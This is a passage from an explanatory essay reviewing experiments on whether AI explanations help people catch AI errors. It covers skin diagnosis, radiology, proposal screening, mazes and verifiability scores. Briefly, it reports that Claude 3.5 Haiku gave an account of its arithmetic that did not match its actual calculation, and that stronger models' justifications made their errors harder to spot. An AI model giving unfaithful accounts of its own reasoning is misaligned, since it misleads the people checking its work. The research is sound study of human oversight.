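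Another model made the diagnoses, and the researchers had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, explain each one, even when it was wrong. The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed from their unaided level, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
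| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a written explanation raised people's scores by 4.8 points on images the AI got right and lowered them by 6.5 points on images it got wrong. The written explanation still helped overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanation would stop helping overall once the AI's accuracy fell to about 58%.

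If following a wrong answer from the AI did five times as much harm as not following a correct one, that figure would rise to about 87%. The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time.

Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accepting every prediction would have given 83.3%, so lay people and the AI together were less accurate than the AI alone.

The written explanations cited ambiguous or only partly present features more often than absent ones, which were rare. In one case the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited items from the standard melanoma checklist, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The researchers had taught participants that checklist beforehand, so the explanation must have sounded right. But harmless moles can also be lopsided, and nothing in the explanation helped a reader tell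 this one from a melanoma.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations had an advantage over heat maps and similar images, most noticeably among the explanations the dermatologists rated poorly. Lay people apparently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

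### How resistant were the doctors?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. The doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had its help.

Doctors gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), although this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, no kind of explanation changed their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors rely on their own training and resist the AI's errors. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that doctors and lay people differ because a clinician already has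 a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

This theory is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of it. A wrong prediction can only lower a doctor's accuracy on a case the doctor would otherwise have got right, and these doctors would have got few right. Each of the 153 doctors saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 in total. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the others, they would otherwise have got about 44 right, divided among four kinds of explanation. The lay people started at nearly 70% accuracy, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy much further.

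The doctors also ignored a lot of good advice, so some of what looks like resistance to errors was probably underreliance. Their first choice was right about 33% of the time with an AI that was right 79% of the time, so always accepting the AI's answer would have more than doubled their accuracy. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often listed the AI's answer second or third. Listing several diagnoses is a sensible way to hedge, but a doctor who has to start one treatment can't hedge that way.

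A better test of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. They relied on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and a larger share of them counted as "deferential", meaning they were never right on a case the AI got wrong. But people can meet this definition through lack of skill, without deferring to the AI. In the experiment with moles, a person who ignored the AI and was right about 70% of images would misjudge both images the AI got wrong 9% of the time, and so count as deferential. At 50% accuracy, this would happen 25% of the time. So the finding that deferential people had lower unaided accuracy follows partly from the definition.

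Written explanations did have one benefit for doctors, whose confidence followed their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). This could be useful in an emergency department, where a doctor who is unsure can order another test.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Half made their own diagnosis first, and the other half saw the AI's from the start, then reviewed their decision with it hidden. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that people who saw the AI first tended to defer to it more, especially doctors who saw written explanations.

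The results support this only weakly. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or doctors. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, but this was not significant either. Among doctors with written explanations it was 19 points higher, but that is a difference of only three or four people, because the 153 doctors were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 in each.

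This experiment doesn't show that asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first leads to better diagnoses. It is still plausible that seeing an answer early sways people, and asking first adds little work if the doctor was going to make a diagnosis anyway.

### Agreement on matters of judgment

People also screen things for which no one can look up the right answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, in which 228 people screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or with its recommendation and written reasons.

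Some criteria were factual, such as whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. The effect of the reasons depended on which kind of criterion GPT-4 had used to reject a proposal.

| GPT-4's ground for rejection | Passed by screeners without AI | Change with bare recommendation | Change with reasons |
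|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 41% | −23 points | −20 points |
| Matter of opinion | 76% | −20 points | −32 points |

Seeing GPT-4's reasons made screeners follow it more often only on matters of opinion. This may be because screeners could check the application for something factual, such as a missing prototype, but had nothing so definite to look for when the reason was that a project was unconvincing. Consistent with this, among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual rejections. But the researchers didn't control how much people clicked, and screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view.

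Following GPT-4 more often did not lead to better choices. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later analysis of all 3,002 decisions, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that people screened better with either kind of AI help than without AI, but that reasons did not improve their choices further. They also warn that reasons may lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals that have high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced.

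The emergency doctor's task has a correct answer, unlike deciding whether a proposal deserves funding. But parts of the task resemble the opinion criteria. The doctor can check "the patient has a fever" with a thermometer, but may have no quick way to check a judgment like "the shadow looks more like infection than fluid."

### Does it matter how persuasive the explanation is?

If fluent prose makes people agree, more persuasive prose might make them agree more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67%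 to 76% of cases, depending on the task and style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The result for persuasive explanations was in the same direction but weaker, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

An exploratory analysis suggests that more agreement with a fairly good AI didn't help because the increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases. If a person accepts two more of its right answers and two more of its wrong ones, their total number of correct decisions stays the same. But two is a much larger share of the 30 wrong answers than of the 70 right ones, so the person has become worse at telling them apart.

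About 30% of people given neutral explanations or none were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those given persuasive ones, but this difference was not significant. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people's answers, even though the researchers started the clock only after the text had fully appeared. A doctor with one minute would also lose time reading the explanation.

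### Radiologists who did better with reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, with no time limit. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4.

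| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4 right on its own | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

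But asking GPT-4 to work step by step also made its advice more accurate. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the standard answer. Radiologists who ignored the reasoning would still have benefited from the extra correct answer. The published rates make it possible to estimate how much. Averaged over the cases, they are:

| | Standard answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
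| GPT-4 right | 75% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 89% | 92% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 28% | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4 to a correct diagnosis in 66.7% of all cases with the standard answer (0.75 × 0.889) and 73.9% with step-by-step reasoning (0.80 × 0.924). This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the groups. About 4.4 points come from GPT-4 being right more often, and about 2.8 from radiologists accepting more of its right answers. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups, so catching errors seems to have contributed nothing.

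The 2.8 points could still be a real benefit of the reasoning. Radiologists accepted more right answers without accepting noticeably more wrong ones, so they became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The lay people did not appear to improve in this way. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but they point out that this excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect.

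Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained mistakes, compared with 90.8% when it was sound. This doesn't quite fit the idea that they were checking the reasoning, since mistakes should then have made them more hesitant. With the standard answer, acceptance was lower when the brief explanation contained mistakes (81.2% compared with 90.1%), but this is based on very few cases. The groups were also small, with 23 radiologists seeing the reasoning and 24 the standard answer. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage of the reasoning over the standard answer was no longer statistically significant.

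The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising because the list is the closest of the three formats to a contrastive explanation. It says why the alternatives are less likely, which is how doctors are used to thinking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Some of the errors may also have been especially easy to believe, since the three formats weren't wrong on the same cases. Similarly, comparing pneumonia with heart failure could make the emergency doctor more likely to overlook a blood clot in the lung.

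### What could explain the different results?

The simplest reason these results differ is how accurate the AI is compared with the person. Any explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy if the AI is much better than they are, and do little if the two are about equal. Lay people judging moles were less accurate than their AI, and GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. In both experiments, explanations that increased agreement raised overall accuracy. In Bansal's experiments, the AI and the people were about equally good, and explanations did not change overall accuracy. This accounts for much of the disagreement about whether explanations "work", because many studies report only overall accuracy.

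Expertise is the obvious candidate to explain whether people catch errors. The comparison of doctors with medical students suggests that experience helps, and Xu and colleagues found that people with more expertise in skin conditions were less likely to defer to the AI. But the 457 hospital clinicians had plenty of relevant knowledge and a baseline accuracy of 73%, and biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by about 9 percentage points with explanations and 11 without. Their accuracy had much more room to fall than that of the primary care doctors, so their result is the better guide to how an emergency doctor might respond. In the MIT Solve experiment, reasons had about the same effect on experts as on other people when GPT-4 recommended rejection, although "expert" meant someone connected to the organisation.

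Specialists may do better still. Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma with an AI that gave explanations were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than with one that didn't, averaged across cancerous and harmless lesions. However, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested heat maps for diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces and found that AI with explanations had little effect on performance. Participants found the support most useful when it agreed with their own reasoning and so was least likely to correct them.

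Expertise probably helps by giving people intuitions that can conflict with the AI's answer. In 2023, Valerie Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using AI predictions. People overrode the AI when they had a sense of the right answer, of which features ought to matter, or of where the AI was likely to fail. The researchers also found that explanations listing features increased overreliance, while similar examples helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. A doctor who expects fever to matter will be reassured by an explanation that cites fever, even if the patient has heart failure and a fever from something else. To change the doctor's mind, the explanation would have to mention something the doctor didn't expect.

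This may also explain why the format has no consistent effect. Similar images helped in Chen's study, but in the mole experiment they made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions. Those images all carried the label the AI had predicted, so they could only support its answer. Showing the most similar melanomas alongside the most similar harmless moles would have let people compare. The written explanations for moles were also one-sided, because the researchers had asked GPT-4V to explain an answer without giving it the option to reject it.

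The MIT Solve result suggests that whether a task gives people a definite fact to check may matter more than the format of the explanation. People followed explained recommendations more readily when they had no such fact. Experts can check more claims than lay people can, so an apparent effect of expertise may partly reflect how much of the explanation the reader can test. None of these trials directly varied how much readers could test while keeping the AI's answers the same.

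### What experiments with GPT-4 say about current models

All four recent experiments with written explanations used models from the GPT-4 family. Xu and colleagues collected their data between March and September 2024. Spitzer and colleagues ran their trial in late 2025, but with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Current models are far more capable, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size with them.

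The tendency to agree with a fluent explanation probably applies to newer models too, since it comes from the reader. Marusich and colleagues gave newer models the same prompts they had given GPT-4o and compared the predictions and the text. They don't expect people to react very differently to the newer models, but they haven't tested this on people.

If lay people reacted to a new AI exactly as they did to the one that judged moles, but it was right 95% of the time instead of 83%, the written explanation would beat the bare prediction by about 4.2 points overall, compared with 2.9 in the experiment. It would still make people just as much worse on the cases the AI got wrong. As its AI improved, a hospital that cares only about average accuracy would therefore have more reason to add such explanations, but one that keeps a doctor in the process to catch the remaining errors would have the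 same reason as before to avoid them.

Those errors may also become harder to catch as models improve, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes and can give more convincing arguments for wrong answers. But it might also be better at indicating when its answers are uncertain, which GPT-4V had little chance to do when it was explaining another model's diagnosis.

The radiologists' result is the most likely to change. More than half of their advantage over the standard answer came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason step by step. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so hiding their reasoning from the doctor wouldn't make their answers worse. If the rest of the result held, showing the reasoning would add at most about three points, because doctors would accept more right answers.

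## What makes an explanation quick to verify?

Fok and Weld theorize that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They concede that this may look self-evident, but most research on explanations has aimed instead to describe the model's reasoning accurately.

To support the theory, they sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible. In all five tasks where they judged that it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence, without an explanation.

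The fit is perfect, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. A stronger test would make the same explanation easier or harder to check while keeping the AI's answers the same. Experiments with mazes come close to this.

### Slow to solve, quick to check

Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

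Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. Fok and Weld compare the maze with a colouring problem. For example, can someone colour 20 towns on a map with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour? There are 3²⁰ ways to colour the towns, or about 3.5 billion, and a search may have to try many of them. But if 40 roads join the towns, anyone can check a finished colouring by comparing 40 pairs of towns.

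The drawn path shows only whether that one path works. If it crosses a wall, there may be another path that doesn't, so the person still has to search the maze. If it is valid, it still may not be the best one. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest. A path to the first exit shows that someone can reach it, but doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help people enough to beat the AI. People could then compare three lengths, although they would still have to trust that each line was the shortest path to its exit.

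To choose between pneumonia and heart failure, a doctor has to compare the evidence for both. Good evidence for pneumonia shows that it is a reasonable diagnosis, but not that it is more likely than heart failure. The doctor also needs some assurance that the software hasn't left out the best evidence for heart failure.

An explanation can also be partly verifiable. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of a path would still save enough work to be useful. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports experiments that support this, including one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but full explanations worked better.

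### Quoting a source and highlighting a review

The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether people can check it. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can verify the answer from that sentence alone.

In the other example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words about its impressive special effects. Those words are in the review, and they are positive, but the reviewer later complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

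Psychologists have studied a similar difference in groups, which usually adopt a correct answer if the member who found it can demonstrate that it is right. Fok and Weld cite four conditions for demonstrating an answer. The members must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a solution. The member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The question of whether a film is good enough to recommend doesn't meet these conditions, and neither did the matters of opinion on which screeners followed GPT-4's reasons most readily.

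### How much can a checkable answer add?

Checkable answers can help even when they are usually wrong, as in Fok and Weld's example of Avery and Blake, who can tell perfectly when the AI is right and solve the other problems themselves. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability p, their combined accuracy is

a + (1 − a)p.

Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but that is enough to raise Avery's accuracy from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

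The formula applies only if the problems the AI solves are no easier for the person than the rest. If Avery could have solved all of them anyway, the AI would not improve Avery's accuracy, but it might still save time. Checking every answer and then solving the problems whose answers fail is faster than solving every problem if a check takes less than *a* times as long as a solution. With this AI, a check would have to take less than a tenth as long. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, checking would still save a little time even if it took almost 90% as long as solving.

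### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 online workers solved mazes. They had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start led to. The researchers wrote the "AI's" answers in advance and made 80% of them correct, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall.

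In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the statistical model's coefficients, which let us estimate how often a typical participant accepted a wrong answer on a typical maze.

| Size of maze | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with drawn path |
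|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25 × 25 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 × 50 | 67% | 27% |

On the smallest mazes, people could see the right exit for themselves, so the path saved them almost no work. On the medium mazes, the difference in overreliance could be due to chance. On the largest mazes, the path reduced overreliance by more than half, and people also chose the right exit more often.

The second and third studies changed the explanation. Some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information as the drawing but take much longer to compare with the maze. For others, the researchers made the AI's mistakes more obvious. The estimates for the 50 × 50 mazes are rough and based on coefficients from several analyses.

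| What people saw besides the answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Written directions | 65% |
| Drawn path | 27% |
| Drawn path that stops at the wall | 7% |
| Drawn path that turns blue after the wall | 0% |

The last two figures are uncertain because only 16 people saw the path that stopped and 15 saw the path that turned blue, with about three wrong answers each. The comparison between written directions and the ordinary drawn path involved many more people. It shows that an explanation can contain everything needed to expose an error and still not help, because checking it is too much work.

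In the fourth study, people earned a bonus of 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers at 1 cent would accept about 28% at 50 cents.

The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no clear preference. On the 25 × 25 mazes, people were willing to give up about 25 credits for a drawn path but only about 7 for written directions. They were also willing to give up much more for a drawn path on these mazes than on the small ones.

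### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance on AI is partly a strategic choice. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking against what they gain by getting the answer right. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed mental biases, such as a tendency to trust anything that comes with an explanation.

We can roughly estimate the value of checking from the fourth study, where someone who accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time. Perfect checking would correct the other 20%, so with a 50-cent bonus it is worth an average of 10 cents per maze. At the studies' basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that equals 30 seconds of work. With a 1-cent bonus, checking would be worth only about half a second per maze. People in the first study had no bonus and still rejected about a third of the wrong answers on the hardest mazes, so money was not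 their only reason to check.

By the same calculation, if the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a check that catches every error is worth a tenth as much per case. People would then have good reason to check less often, unless the explanation became much quicker to check or the remaining errors did more harm.

These results may not apply to a hospital. Wrong answers in the maze always came with a visible flaw, whereas a wrong diagnosis often comes with a true and relevant finding, such as a fever. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that Vasconcelos thinks developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task. In two earlier experiments, the team had an AI answer questions about Wikipedia passages and highlight the answer, but they saw no large effect and stopped early. They think even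 the long version of the task was too easy, because many people just skimmed the five paragraphs for key words. This fits their theory, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in another experiment. Explanations based on features reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if "hard" means something different in each. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Judging whether a model has given a feature the right importance takes knowledge of the subject, which people are least likely to have when they find a decision hard. An emergency doctor can quickly check a blood result, but may not know whether the model gave a faint shadow on a scan the right weight.

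### When people would rather not see the explanation

People also ignore explanations for reasons other than effort. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. Some participants earned more if borrowers repaid, while others had no financial stake in repayment. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation.

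Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, people who earned more from repaid loans were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people who didn't. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. Effort can't explain the gap, because reading the explanation took the same effort either way. Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance, with people avoiding information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

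Supporters of the cost-benefit account could say that people weigh that discomfort too. But if the account can include any motive, it fits every possible result and predicts very little. The maze studies support the narrower claim that people check more when checking takes less effort or when being right pays more.

Chan's second experiment raises a more serious problem, because it shows that people can misjudge the benefits of an explanation. The AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if it confirmed that the gap was the reason, they would know the label was unjustified. But the amount they would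 pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they were led through the logic step by step.

A doctor could make the same mistake. Suppose the doctor knows that the hospital's ordinary X-ray machine has broken down, so all patients are having portable X-rays. The doctor then has more reason than usual to ask whether the portable machine's mark influenced the prediction, but may feel well informed already and not ask.

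### A score for justifications

Language models usually give reasons with their answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether those reasons help people judge if the answers are correct, a property they call error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification, and a rater then judges it with the justification. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is correct and whether it was judged correct without the justification.

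| Cell | AI's answer | Judgment without the justification | Score for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accepted by mistake | 0 |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Correctly rejected | 0 |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Rejected by mistake | 1 |
| True positive (TP) | Right | Correctly accepted | 1 |

For each cell, v is the share of answers that raters judge correctly once they see the justification. The overall score is the average of the four:

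v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

A rater who accepts every answer judges only the right ones correctly, and so scores 0.5. Rejecting everything or guessing also gives 0.5. Under ordinary accuracy, a rater could score well by accepting everything from an accurate AI, but weighting right and wrong answers equally prevents this. A justification can score well only if it helps raters both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

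Most of the raters were language models. To test whether models could fairly substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition-level maths problems. The models agreed moderately with the students, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That is a difference of only about four judgments, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

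### More accurate models, less visible errors

On most of the tests, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. These are the results for grade-school maths problems, with the four cells combined into two averages.

| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Average for wrong answers | Average for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 78% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
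| Tulu3.1-8B | 88% | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 | 98% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

Raters recognised right answers about equally well for every model, but they noticed wrong answers much less often when those came from the larger models.

It is less clear that the larger models' justifications are to blame. A model that gets 98% of 200 questions right leaves only about four wrong answers to study. Those are probably on the hardest or most ambiguous questions, where errors would be difficult to notice with any justification. The raters were also fairly small models, which may be unable to follow a stronger model's mistakes. Llama4-Maverick was an exception on competition maths, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of all, 0.83.

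Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through training and concluded that verifiability stayed flat while accuracy rose. But in their detailed results, v_bal rose for both models on all four tests, by 0.05 to 0.13 from the first version to the last. For Tulu3.1-8B on grade-school maths, it rose from 0.74 to 0.84, entirely because right answers became easier to recognise. The average for wrong answers fell from 0.80 to 0.74, meaning that errors became slightly harder to catch.

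### Changing the wording or adding information

Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal language and shorter text each lowered every model's score on grade-school maths and had small or mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

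Two methods worked, and both added information. For maths, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. Comparing attempts didn't work reliably for factual questions, where a disagreement doesn't show which claim is true. For these questions, a stronger model checked each claim separately, and the rewritten text marked the ones that were false or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

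The second method is less useful when a stronger model checks the claims, because a user could ask that model the original question instead. It makes more sense when the check comes from another kind of source, such as a database or a laboratory. These results suggest that tidying up the paragraph about pneumonia would help the emergency doctor little, but adding the result of a test that distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure could help a lot.

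### What does it cost to demand a checkable answer?

A hospital could require its AI to give only answers that come with something to check. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured the downside of such a requirement on 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

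The researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, for either the finished grid or a program that would produce it. A person can run the program on the example pairs to see whether it reproduces them, but would have to solve the puzzle to check a finished grid. The model solved 93 puzzles when it gave only the grid, and 68 with the best method that produced programs. The grid-only method may have done better partly because it used more model calls per puzzle than the others.

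The check was also better at catching wrong programs than at confirming right ones. A program that failed on the examples almost never gave the right answer on the new grid, but passing was much weaker evidence of success, because many rules can fit a few examples. The researchers found programs that reproduced every example for 106 puzzles, but solved at most 68 of those puzzles, or 64%. By comparison, the unchecked grids were right for 78% of all puzzles.

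The programs did solve seven puzzles that the other method never solved. A system that writes programs can also stop once it has found two that pass the check and give different answers, which cut model calls by up to 38% with little loss of accuracy. A short automated search that modified existing programs solved about nine more puzzles without calling the model again.

Giving up some accuracy for checkable answers is worthwhile only if people check them well enough. Suppose one AI is right in 90% of cases but gives doctors nothing to check, while another is right in 80% and gives checkable answers. If doctors wrongly reject 2% of the second AI's right answers, they must catch more than 58% of its errors to do better than by accepting every answer from the first. People can do this when an error is as obvious as a line through a wall, but lay people and clinicians rarely came close in the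 trials of written and visual explanations.

### When a check can't settle the answer

Fok and Weld describe several cases where a person can check an explanation and still not know whether the answer is right. In the film review, the AI gave a believable reason for a wrong answer. Similarly, a doctor who confirms a fever unrelated to the lungs will become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

An AI can also be right for a bad reason. If a model that looks for lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor should distrust its reasoning, but the patient may still have cancer. Similarly, a doctor who discovers that a pneumonia prediction depended on the portable machine's mark can no longer treat it as evidence of pneumonia, but has no new evidence of heart failure either. The doctor has to start the diagnosis again and has saved no time.

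Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again, because it depends partly on chance events that haven't happened yet. In the diagnosis example, the woman already has pneumonia, heart failure or both, and another test may show which. The linear model's "pneumonia" is wrong for 31% of patients, and nobody can tell which ones from those four findings alone, but a fifth finding could still separate them from the rest.

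### Does a checkable explanation have to be faithful?

An explanation can be verifiable without being faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 didn't match its calculation, but a reader who follows those steps can still confirm the sum. Fok and Weld point out that people also reach answers quickly and work out the justification afterwards. A faithful explanation, such as a list of the thousands of weights in a large linear model, can also be impossible to use.

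They conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time when an AI is reliable, and that developers need them to find faults. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* makes the related argument that researchers should design and judge explanations by the purpose they serve.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Rudin argues that people who can't trust an explanation can't fully trust the model either, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a believable but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Fok and Weld reply that in the experiments they reviewed, people made no better decisions with readable models than with explanations that only approximate a black box. This evidence is weaker than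 it seems, because few of those explanations let people verify the answer, so faithful and unfaithful ones may have been equally useless.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the explanation is about. If the software reports that the woman's heart-strain marker is normal, the doctor can check her blood results, and it makes no difference whether the model used the marker. A hospital could therefore keep its most accurate model and have separate software look for evidence like this, instead of sacrificing accuracy to make the model itself give checkable answers. But if the software reports that the portable machine's mark had no influence on the prediction, the doctor can't check this by examining the patient, and the claim is useful only if it is faithful to how the model made the prediction.

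## What does a time limit do to the person checking?

An explanation that is easy to check helps only if the doctor has time to check it. The radiologists who did better with GPT-4's reasoning had no time limit, but an emergency doctor may have a minute for the breathless woman while other patients wait. A time limit leaves less time for checking and also changes how people use that time.

### How hurrying changes a judgement

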